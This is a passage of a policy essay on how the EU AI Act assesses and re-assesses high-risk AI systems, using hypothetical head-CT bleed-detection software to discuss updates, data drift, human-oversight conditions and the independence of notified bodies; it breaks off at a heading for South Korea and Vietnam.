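A notified body assesses the head-CT software once, and hospitals may then use it for years. In that time the company may release a new version, a hospital may replace its scanners, or a manager may give radiologists less time for each scan. EU law requires a new assessment for some changes to the software and relies mainly on monitoring to catch changes in the data. It has no clear rule for changes in the workplace.

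### When the company updates the software

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will go on using it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

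When a product changes, the Commission's guide to product rules lets the manufacturer reuse tests on aspects that the change did not affect (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). If the head-CT company redesigns only the screen, it can probably keep its robustness results but needs a new trial with radiologists.

It is often hard to tell whether an update affects compliance. Schnurr imagines a retailer that bought a hiring tool to rank outside applicants, then starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of the modified tool, with a provider's duties. The answer is much less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the tool's settings, or if the vendor swaps in a newer language model.

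Even an improvement can make a certificate out of date. Suppose an update cuts the head-CT software's errors from 20 to 5 in every 1,000 scans. Patients are better off, but when errors are rare, people tend to miss a larger share of them, so the share caught in the original trial may no longer apply.

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning its changes in advance. Article 43 explicitly allows this for systems that keep learning after sale, and the definition of substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan to "retrain the model on new data" would cover almost any change. A notified body should accept only plans that limit the changes and set a test that each new version must pass.

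### The American version: change control plans

US law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device since December 2022. The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it first finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the company will change, and whether all users will get the same version. The head-CT company might plan to retrain its software for scanners from one new manufacturer.
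- **Modification protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The new version might have to find at least 90% of bleeds on scans from the new machines and do no worse on the old ones.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The device must keep its intended use, and a company that departs from its protocol may need a new submission. The phrase "foreseen or planned" in the EU AI Act could support the same arrangement, but the Act does not specify what a plan must contain.

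Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the plans work. A public summary can show that a device has one, but the company documents later updates in its own quality system. The number of plans that the FDA authorised in 2025 and 2026 would show that companies can write acceptable ones, but not whether the fourth version of a device is as good as the first. A laboratory would have to run successive versions on the same secret collection of scans to find that out.

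A plan can also work for one product and cause problems in another. Schnurr gives another example, in which a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second system on the ward uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The surgical system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores that mean something different from those used to validate it, so it may get worse even though it hasn't been changed.

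Small updates can add up, too. If the plan allows each of ten updates to lower sensitivity by one percentage point, a product's sensitivity can fall from 95% to 85% without breaking the plan. The obvious remedy is to compare every version with the one that the notified body assessed, not with the previous release. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, but also suggests checking periodically whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

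### When the data drift

Software can start to perform worse without any update because the scans or patients change, which engineers call drift. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner or start to admit older patients, and the software then processes images unlike those it was tested on. This is not a substantial modification, because nobody has changed the AI system.

The main safeguard is post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from the product's use and decides whether to correct anything. Article 72 of the Act requires a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the plan, but the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template to give providers more flexibility. These are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the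 rules start for hiring tools and other Annex III systems. Because the template is voluntary, it will be harder to compare one provider's monitoring with another's.

Drift also takes time to detect. The Stockholm hospital that compared three head-CT tools saw 176 bleeds in five months. If a tool's miss rate there doubled from 5% to 10%, expected misses over that period would rise from about nine to about 18. An alarm set at 15 misses would go off about four times in five after such a change, and rarely if the rate had stayed at 5%. But someone would have to follow up every patient to count the misses. Pooling data from many hospitals would detect drift faster, though it can hide a problem that affects only one of them.

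A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for Annex III systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*. The notified body's periodic audits may reveal a problem sooner. The 2026 regulation extended these audits to products like the head-CT software, and the medical device rules already require an audit at least once a year.

If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. This rule comes from Article 44, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, and applies whatever caused the problem. The body could, for example, restrict the certificate to the scanners on which the software still works.

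### Is it still the same system?

Behind these rules is an old philosophical puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner has replaced every plank. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that an AI system remains the same over time if three things do:

- its function, such as detecting haemorrhages;
- its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the requirements it must meet in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
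- its "trustworthiness level", a combined score for how well it currently meets them.

On this view, whether a system remains the same depends very little on its parts. A company could replace the entire model and still have the same system, but it could have a different system if performance fell, even if it hadn't changed the model.

Ferrario applies the test to a tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists nothing essential has changed, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Ferrario sides with the clinicians because the new constraints and explanations altered the profile, unless the provider had planned the changes in advance.

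The Act's definition of substantial modification covers the function and the profile fairly well, but not the overall level, so it misses drift. Ferrario's proposal to divide the level into a few bands would catch drift, because a fall into a lower band would prompt a reassessment. Small fluctuations within a band would not.

The combined score is the weakest part of the proposal. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one property may be tolerable if the others remain high, and that the weights depend on the designer. High accuracy could then keep the score up even if human oversight collapsed. A separate minimum for each property would be safer. A notified body also doesn't need the metaphysics, since it only has to decide whether the old evidence still supports what it certified.

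### From two minutes to 30 seconds

Suppose the radiologists in the head-CT company's trial had two minutes per scan, and the notified body relied on that trial. A hospital short of radiologists then uses the same software on the same kind of scans, but gives its radiologists only 30 seconds per scan.

The definition of substantial modification requires "a change to an AI system", and a new rota does not seem to be one. On that reading, the certificate remains valid. But Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes changes to human oversight arrangements. On this broader reading, the hospital could become the provider of a new medical AI system because a manager shortened the time per scan, though a court would probably hesitate to go that far.

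A better legal argument starts from the intended purpose, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use" the provider specified. If the instructions require two minutes per scan and the hospital allows 30 seconds, it is using the software outside its intended purpose. It is also breaking its duty under *Article 26* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) to take measures to ensure that it follows the instructions. If the instructions don't mention time, a patient's lawyer could still argue that the hospital denied its overseers the "necessary support" the same article requires. The hospital would reply that 30 seconds is enough, and there is no agreed figure to prove it wrong.

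The hospital knows about the change because it made it. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), it must monitor the system, and it must inform others and suspend use if there is a risk. Read literally, however, the duty to inform and suspend applies when using the system as instructed creates a risk. A hospital that ignores the instructions is already in breach, but that wording does not clearly require it to report itself. It may not even realise it has to monitor the system. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who prepares deployers for the Act says many of them treat such duties as the vendor's job.

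The provider must monitor the system for problems, but it has to keep the system's logs only when it controls them. If the software runs on the hospital's own servers, the provider may see nothing unless its contract gives it access. The notified body may not audit the provider again for months.

**Who is liable?** A patient whose bleed went unnoticed might sue both the hospital and the company. The claim against the hospital would rest on national law, and failing to spend the two minutes required by the instructions would be strong evidence of negligence. The claim against the company would fall under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The company would argue that software with a published miss rate is not defective just because it missed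 one bleed. But a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as the instructions, and the company could easily foresee that radiologists would be overworked. If the software was defective, the hospital's share of the blame would not reduce the company's liability to the patient, although the company could try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

### What the logs would reveal

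The override rate is a poor alarm, as these invented figures for 1,000 scans show.

| Situation | Software errors | Share caught | Correct answers overridden | Override rate | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, two minutes | 20 | 80% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 8.9 |
| 30 seconds, radiologists defer to the software | 20 | 30% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 16.9 |
| Two minutes, improved software | 5 | 80% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6.0 |
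| 30 seconds, radiologists make hasty overrides | 20 | 30% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 28.7 |

A fall to 0.9% could mean that oversight has collapsed or that the software has improved. In the last row, the rate is unchanged, but the hospital has more wrong results than the 20 it would get from the software alone.

Time per case is more useful here. The software can record how long each scan is open before the radiologist confirms the result, and a drop in the median from 120 seconds to 30 would show up within days. That drop would not prove harm, since some radiologists read quickly and well, and a long time may only mean that the radiologist answered the phone with the scan open.

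A hospital can measure the catch rate directly by periodically seeding errors. Suppose each of twenty radiologists gets one seeded error every three months, and the hospital investigates if they catch 12 or fewer of the 20. If the true catch rate is still 80%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of rounds. If it has fallen to 30%, an investigation is almost certain. A fall to 70% would trigger one in only about a quarter of rounds, so the hospital should also add up the results over a year.

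The seeded errors have to appear in the ordinary queue. In a quiet room with no time limit, the same radiologists might catch 80% again, and the test would miss the problem it was meant to find. Using the ordinary queue goes against the advice of Spain's AI supervisor, but the hospital could reduce the risk that someone acts on a seeded error. It could use archived scans under invented names and have the software reveal each error as soon as the radiologist confirms a result, before a report goes to anyone else.

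### Should a certificate state the conditions of oversight?

A notified body could write the conditions of the trial into the certificate. The certificate might state that radiologists catch at least 70% of the bleeds the software misses if they have two minutes per scan, have completed the company's training and use version 4.2 on the listed scanners. Ferrario's checklist for comparing AI systems similarly covers the human oversight conditions on which a system depends, how long a finding of sameness holds, and the events that should prompt a new check.

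With such a certificate, the 30-second hospital could no longer claim that the evidence covered its way of working. A buyer could also see before signing that it needs more radiologists. The instructions would also have to include the conditions, because Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions and does not mention the certificate. A breach at one hospital should not invalidate the certificate for the others.

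The main danger is that providers would use conditions to protect themselves. A company could demand five minutes per scan, knowing that hardly any hospital will comply, and then blame the hospital for every missed bleed. Ben Green makes a similar complaint, that oversight rules shift responsibility onto the overseer. The Act limits this tactic somewhat, since providers must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which surely includes rushed reading.

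The notified body could guard against it by asking for a trial at several speeds. Suppose radiologists catch 80% of the missed bleeds with two minutes per scan, 72% with one minute and 30% with 30 seconds. If the pass mark is 70% and the margin of error is small enough, the certificate can set a minimum of one minute, which more hospitals can meet than a minimum of two. This trial costs more than one at a single speed because radiologists have to read more scans, but it also shows roughly where oversight starts to fail.

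The notified body has no general right to inspect the hospital to check that it meets the conditions. But it can check whether the software records reading times and warns both the hospital and the company when the weekly median falls below the minimum. It can also ask the company to use its contracts with hospitals to obtain access to those records and to the results of seeded errors. The yearly audit of the company would then include figures from each hospital, making it easy to spot a hospital with a median reading time of 30 seconds.

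## Are designated bodies competent and independent enough?

To certify the head-CT software for use under stated conditions of oversight, a notified body would have to judge an experiment on radiologists. It might also have to refuse a certificate to the company that pays its fees. Few organisations have experience with such experiments on AI products, and auditors in other fields have often been lenient with the companies that pay them.

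### Expertise in people

*Article 31*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a notified body to always have enough technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The body may hire outside specialists, but it needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work.

Article 31 does not mention psychology or human factors, the study of how people use equipment, but there is a fairly good argument that it requires some knowledge of both. Staff must know about the human oversight requirement, and they can hardly judge whether oversight is "effective" if none of them can assess an experiment. A machine-learning engineer might not notice, for example, that the head-CT company had counted one radiologist's twenty answers as twenty independent results. But nothing in the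 article clearly stops a notifying authority from accepting a lawyer who has studied Article 14 instead.

Accreditation does not guarantee that a certifier is competent to test human oversight. If a certifier meets the harmonised standards for assessors, authorities presume that it also meets the requirements of Article 31, as far as those standards cover them. An accreditor checks whether the certifier meets the standards by reading its procedures, interviewing its staff and watching them work. ISO/IEC 17065, the preferred standard for assessments under Annex VII, requires the certifier to work out what competence each task needs and show that its staff have it, but does not list academic disciplines. A certifier that thinks a checklist is enough for human oversight will not look for psychologists, and without a standard for user trials, the accreditor has little basis for objecting.

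Accreditors have closed a similar gap before. For some products, their preferred standard for notified bodies covers only audits of management systems. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, the European association of accreditation bodies therefore added a condition that auditors must know the product well enough to make professional judgments about it. The association could add a similar condition about experiments with users, though its preferences are not legally binding. The Commission could also include the condition in its planned guidelines on the competence and designation of notified bodies.

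Notified bodies for medical devices start with an advantage because they already read usability reports. A firm that has mainly tested the accuracy of face recognition may never have needed to read one.

### The codes in Annex XIV

A notifying authority designates a body only for particular kinds of AI system. The 2026 regulation added a list of codes to identify these kinds, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV* reproduces the list.

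| Codes | What they describe | Number | Head-CT software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | 11 | Medical devices |
| AIB | The biometric use | 3 | None |
| AIH | The AI technique | 8 | Image and video |

A body needs one code for the product or biometric use and another for the technique. So a firm that is competent in medical devices but has only worked with software that analyses tables of laboratory values should not assess software that analyses head scans. The European Parliament and Council expect requiring both codes to ensure that bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess.

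Holding the right codes does not show that a body can assess human oversight, because no code covers human factors. The codes classify AI systems, not the skills needed to assess them, so a body can hold both codes needed for the head-CT software without ever having watched a radiologist use such a product. The Commission can add codes, but only for further types of AI system. Expertise in human factors would fit better as a condition of every designation, since every high-risk system needs human oversight.

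The technique codes also vary in how specific they are. Machine learning has separate codes for tables, sound, text and images, while all generative AI shares one code. AI agents fall under a code for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". An agent built on a language model is also generative AI, so it is unclear whether its assessor needs one of these codes or both. Nannini and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the draft standards define an agent, and that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. An authority that designates a body to assess agents will have to decide for itself what expertise the body needs.

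### How many bodies are there?

Very few bodies appear to have been designated under the AI Act, and there may still be none. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, and the Commission lists designated bodies in a public database called NANDO. The Bundesnetzagentur describes the designation procedure on its website but names no body that has completed it.

Some firms have obtained accreditation, the step before designation. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first to be accredited for biometric AI under the Act. BSI (2026), its British competitor, announced a temporary accreditation two weeks later. The Dutch accreditation council granted both. A member state still has to designate DEKRA, although Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* called it "officially authorized" to do conformity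 assessments.

Governments are partly responsible for the delay. Each member state was supposed to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. Some member states were still late in appointing the authorities that designate bodies for AI medical devices, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. Germany's implementing law cleared the country's upper house only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*.

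The 2026 regulation introduces a single application that is meant to speed up designation. A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can apply once and go through one examination, if the product law offers such a procedure. A body that already holds designations under several product laws needs only one under the AI Act, and it can reuse its existing documents.

Until then, existing bodies can use the transitional power to check compliance with the AI Act's requirements. They can do so only if the authority that designated them under the product law examined their independence and competence, including their knowledge of AI, at the time. An authority that designated a medical device body in 2020 can hardly have tested its knowledge of an act adopted in 2024, so on a strict reading, few bodies would qualify.

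The dates don't fit together well either. The regulation's recitals describe the transitional power as lasting 18 months, so it would end at about the deadline for applications, 28 January 2028. If it does, a body whose application is still pending could not assess the head-CT software in the six months before the requirements start, when the software's maker most needs a certificate. But the operative article sets a deadline only for the application, and a recital cannot override it, so the better reading is probably that the body may continue assessing products while it waits.

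Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that the system will be ready. It thinks designation may not start until early 2027, after the EU and member states have adopted further rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the products. Team-NB expects bottlenecks, and expects late standards to make each assessment more complicated. Its members have a reason to stress the danger, since they would like an easier path to designation, but medical device certification has had similar bottlenecks before.

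### The queue for medical devices

The EU adopted its current Medical Devices Regulation in 2017 and made every notified body apply for designation again. Applications opened that November, and the first body received its designation about 14 months later, in January 2019.

According to the European Commission, there were 36 designated bodies by October 2022. Manufacturers had sent them 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Certification typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 21,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and the bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. In March 2023, lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, because they wanted to avoid shortages in hospitals.

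If designation under the AI Act starts in February 2027 and moves at the same speed, the first body will be ready in about April 2028, and the head-CT company will have its certificate between May and October 2029. The requirements will have applied for at least nine months by then, which is why the transitional power matters.

The AI queue should be shorter because it will contain only products with high-risk AI, and models already on sale can stay on the market until their design changes significantly. Many of the bodies will also be the same firms, with years of experience of the medical rules. But they will be looking for AI specialists, whom technology companies can pay far more.

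A queue also puts pressure on lawmakers, who allowed more time in 2023 but could also require fewer assessments. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that a reform of the medical device rules now before the European Parliament could bring fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has a financial interest in the outcome.

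### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality management and examined its design documents.

Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. PIP staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or inspect the company's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. In March 2010, French government inspectors visited after reports of ruptured implants and uncovered the fraud. A court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

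The courts found it harder to decide what TÜV Rheinland owed the women. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old medical device directive to visit unannounced, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. It left liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the claim, but in 2020 it ruled in another case that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the highest civil court reopened the dispute in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too.

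PIP shows that an audit of documents reveals little about a product, and that a body may do only what the law clearly requires. Annex VII lets a notified body test the head-CT software with radiologists but does not clearly oblige it to, so a body could again check only the documents. PIP is weaker evidence that a body won't look closely at a company that pays it, although it is often cited as proof of this. A determined fraudster might also have fooled a public inspector who announced every visit.

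An AI company could deceive a notified body more easily than PIP did by hiding barrels of silicone. It could submit results from a larger model than the one it sells, or run three trials with radiologists and report only the best. To detect this, the notified body could check the software's version history and the contracts with the radiologists who took part, just as inspectors could have checked PIP's purchase records.

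### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from Gujarat, India. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes what happened when the regulator changed this arrangement.

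The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In the control group, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the original visit. In the second year, auditors also received more money if their reports were accurate.

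In the control group, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time were more honest only where the new rules applied, so the arrangement mattered more than the auditor's character. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

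Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell exactly how much each contributed. Gujarat's auditors also worked under weak supervision for low fees, whereas a large European certifier could lose its accreditation and a valuable reputation, so the effect in Europe would probably be smaller.

| Change in Gujarat | Position under the AI Act | Could it work for AI? |
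|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | The provider chooses, with one exception | Yes, once several bodies hold the same codes |
| Payment from a central fund | The provider pays the body | Yes, with a fee that reflects the product's complexity |
| Repeat measurements | Authorities can re-examine a product but need not check a fixed share | Very well for robustness, less well for oversight |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Only where there is an agreed right answer |

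The exception covers some systems that the AI Office supervises, such as an emotion recognition tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The 2026 regulation makes the AI Office responsible for assessing these systems before sale if they need outside assessment. The Commission passes the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the job if it performs badly. The provider therefore no longer chooses its assessor. It still pays the body directly, but this matters less if it cannot switch to another. Few products will qualify, and the head-CT software never will, because the exception excludes AI in regulated products.

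Repeat checks should work even better for robustness than they did for pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but the same version of the head-CT software should give the same answers on the same scans, so if a second laboratory gets a different miss rate from those scans, someone has made a mistake or lied.

A repeat trial of human oversight is much less conclusive, because two honest trials can differ by about ten percentage points by chance alone. A second body could expose a company that claimed an 80% catch rate when the true rate was 50%, but not one that reported 72% as 80%. It would learn more by checking the original trial's raw data, including the results of any participants the company left out.

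The law in Gujarat also set a limit, so auditors had to write down a false number to help their clients. Without a limit for oversight, a lenient notified body can accept weak evidence, and nobody could prove that it had done anything wrong. Random assignment would give notified bodies less reason to be lenient, but the law or a standard also needs to set a minimum that someone can check.

### What the defenders of the system can answer

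Defenders of private certification point out that patients can sue notified bodies, as they sued TÜV Rheinland in France, but that case took more than a decade. A patient whose bleed the software missed would have to show that a proper assessment would have kept the software off the market or changed it. That is hard to prove when no standard describes how to assess human oversight properly.

They can also point to state supervision. It did not stop PIP, even though TÜV Rheinland was officially designated throughout. But from 2013, joint teams from the Commission and several countries began to examine medical notified bodies, and the number of bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years. Some left by choice, but the authorities clearly became harder to satisfy.

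Unannounced audits are a direct response to PIP. The medical device rules now require one at least every five years, so the head-CT company will face them. Annex VII does not mention them, so the face-recognition company will face only periodic audits, which it may be able to prepare for. But a surprise visit to a software office may not reveal much. The notified body would learn more by obtaining the software from a customer without warning and checking that it matches the certified version.

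Certification can work well even when companies pay their own certifiers. In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton describes how private certifiers, which food companies pay, largely overcame the fraud that was common in American kosher food a century ago. The certifiers compete on reputation, watch one another because they rely on each other's ingredient approvals, and answer to customers who care a great deal about mistakes.

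Competition can make certifiers more lenient. Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors passed cars at a higher rate, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Car owners wanted a pass and had little interest in a strict test. Similarly, a notified body with a two-year queue can reject a bad product without running out of work, while one that is short of work may not want to. Adding more bodies to relieve the shortage would shorten the queue but give providers more chances to look for a lenient one, unless somebody else chooses the body for them.

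Hospitals that buy head-CT software have some reason to prefer certifiers known for demanding trials, much as kosher consumers prefer strict certifiers. A hospital suffers if the software misses bleeds, and its radiologists may notice the misses. An employer that buys a face-recognition system suffers less when the system wrongly flags a visitor as a banned person, and the visitor has no say in who certifies it.

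Auditors' training matters as well as who pays them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when the team had less training or experience, or when an auditor had visited the factory before. These are correlations, and the factories may have differed in other ways. The findings still suggest that a notified body should rotate the people who assess a product and teach them how to judge a trial of human oversight. It could do both before lawmakers change who pays.

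## Who else could do the testing?

A notified body does not have to do all the testing itself. The maker, a public authority, the hospital or a specialist laboratory could each do part of it, and some of them already do so for other products.

### The maker alone

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and no agency approves a new model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars from dealers and tests them against federal safety standards. It also investigates suspected defects and can order a recall.

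The best argument for this system is that products reach buyers without waiting in a queue, and the agency can focus on those that show signs of trouble. The manufacturer also can't use someone else's certificate to avoid responsibility. This could work fairly well for robustness. An authority could buy a copy of the head-CT software, run it on a secret collection of scans, and order a recall if it missed too many bleeds, though patients would bear the risk until then.

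Human oversight is harder to police after sale. In October 2015, Tesla released Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. No federal standard covered how well drivers supervise such a system, so Tesla did not have to certify this. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2016 after a driver died in Florida, and closed it in early 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. In 2024, NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and began to investigate whether the recall had solved the problem.

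That took eight years, even though car crashes are hard to overlook. A missed bleed is much harder to notice, because a patient who dies two days later may seem to have just got worse. Self-certification is therefore a poor way to test oversight, unless the law at least makes the company publish how many errors its overseers catch.

### A public authority

The FDA reviews many medical devices itself. In 2018 it authorised OsteoDetect, software that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. The maker, Imagen, had tested the software alone on 1,000 images and had also asked 24 clinicians to read 200 cases with and without it. The clinicians did better with the software. A government regulator has therefore already reviewed a study much like the trial proposed for the head-CT software, though without seeded errors.

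A device maker cannot take its application to a more lenient agency than the FDA, and it pays a fee from an official schedule whatever the FDA decides. But critics say these fees fund a substantial part of the agency's device reviews and come with targets for speed, which may make the agency too accommodating.

State review also depends on what the state chooses to examine. Makers usually sell bleed detectors in the United States as triage software, which only moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. The FDA generally reviews such software for accuracy and speed and does not expect a study of radiologists using it. FDA clearance doesn't guarantee robustness either. All three tools in the Stockholm comparison had it, and two missed more than a third of the bleeds.

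The EU AI Act relies on standards and conformity assessment instead of this model of authorisation by a public authority, as Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. The Act makes two exceptions, which both mostly concern biometrics.

The first covers biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, and for the EU's own institutions. If such a system needs outside assessment, Article 43 makes the market surveillance authority act as the notified body. For national police and immigration systems this will often be the data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. The provider cannot choose its assessor, and the assessor does not depend on the provider for business. But a data protection authority may know a lot about privacy law and very little about running face-matching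 tests or experiments on border guards. If a certified system later goes wrong, the authority also has to investigate a product it approved.

The second exception is the new Article 75(1e), under which the AI Office arranges for notified bodies to assess some systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It also covers systems built on the model of another company in the same group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council left other systems with national authorities, including AI in regulated products and systems for critical infrastructure and the courts. Most of the remaining high-risk uses need only internal control, so the rule will mainly matter for biometric systems, and only while their providers have not fully applied harmonised standards.

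The provider cannot choose its assessor but still pays it directly, so the rule makes the assessor only partly independent of the provider. The assessor may also certify the provider's other products under the ordinary rules and want to keep that business.

Article 75(1e) could do more for oversight than for robustness. A laboratory can rerun a robustness test whoever hired it. For oversight, the main problem is that nobody has agreed on a test. The Commission could write one trial protocol and require every body working on its behalf to use it. The regulation allows this but does not require it. It requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but weakens that promise by adding "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure".

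### The hospital

Hospitals already test some of their equipment before using it. EU radiation protection law requires acceptance testing of a CT scanner before its first clinical use, and further tests at regular intervals. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for the software that analyses the scans.

Only the hospital can test its own staff, scanners and queue. It also gets a smaller margin of error from the same number of tests. A company that tests twelve radiologists wants to draw conclusions about all radiologists, so differences between people add to its margin of error, whereas a hospital that tests all twelve of its radiologists only wants to know about those twelve. If each radiologist faces ten different seeded errors and they catch 80% overall, the margin is about ±7 percentage points for the hospital and, with the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, about ±10 for the company.

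Local tests can also expose poor robustness. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis alarm, used by hundreds of American hospitals, on patients at their own hospital. It missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of all admissions. A test before purchase could have revealed this.

The strongest argument against relying on hospitals is that they test too late and duplicate each other's work. A hospital has usually signed the contract before it tests the software, and whoever bought it wants the test to go well. If 300 hospitals each test the same screen, they may all find the same faulty label, which a single trial before sale would have caught. Small hospitals may also have no one who can design the test. Radiologists have reason to worry if their employer records how many errors each of them misses, so the hospital should agree beforehand not to use the results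 in appraisals.

Deployers are therefore best at confirming a result that someone else has established. This applies more to oversight than to robustness, because every site uses the same software but has different radiologists.

### Sandboxes and laboratories

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. According to Ahern, the idea came from the government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of drugs.

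Each EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests in real workplaces. The 2026 regulation also extended the rules on real-world testing outside sandboxes to products such as medical devices. The head-CT company could therefore test its software with a partner hospital under the AI Act, although the medical device rules on clinical investigations still apply.

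Sandboxes suit oversight testing well because they can provide a workplace before the first sale, with an authority watching. Article 57 of the Act requires notified bodies to take the authority's exit report positively into account, to speed up the assessment. Sandboxes add less for robustness, which a laboratory can test without a workplace such as a hospital.

Ahern doubts that many companies will want to join. A sandbox gives no presumption of conformity, so a company can spend months in one and still face the full assessment. Companies also worry about confidentiality. Financial sandboxes have taken a lot of regulators' time to help a few firms, and researchers have produced little evidence of their effects. National sandboxes may also interpret the Act differently, which would let companies look for the most convenient one. A notified body should therefore treat the exit report as evidence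 and check which tests the authority observed.

Specialist laboratories could do much of the same work without the regulator. A good model is PERFORMS, a British scheme in which staff who read screening mammograms test themselves regularly on cases with known answers. In 2023, its researchers used two of the scheme's test sets to compare an AI system with 552 human readers. A laboratory like this has a supply of readers, settled diagnoses and people who can analyse the results, all of which a head-CT company lacks.

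A laboratory can also compare products fairly because it uses the same method for each. The main objection is that a company can hire a laboratory as easily as it can hire a notified body, then hide a bad result and try another laboratory. The notified body could prevent this by choosing the laboratory and requiring the company to register the trial before it starts. With those two conditions, specialist laboratories are probably the best place to test both human oversight and robustness.

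### South Korea and Vietnam

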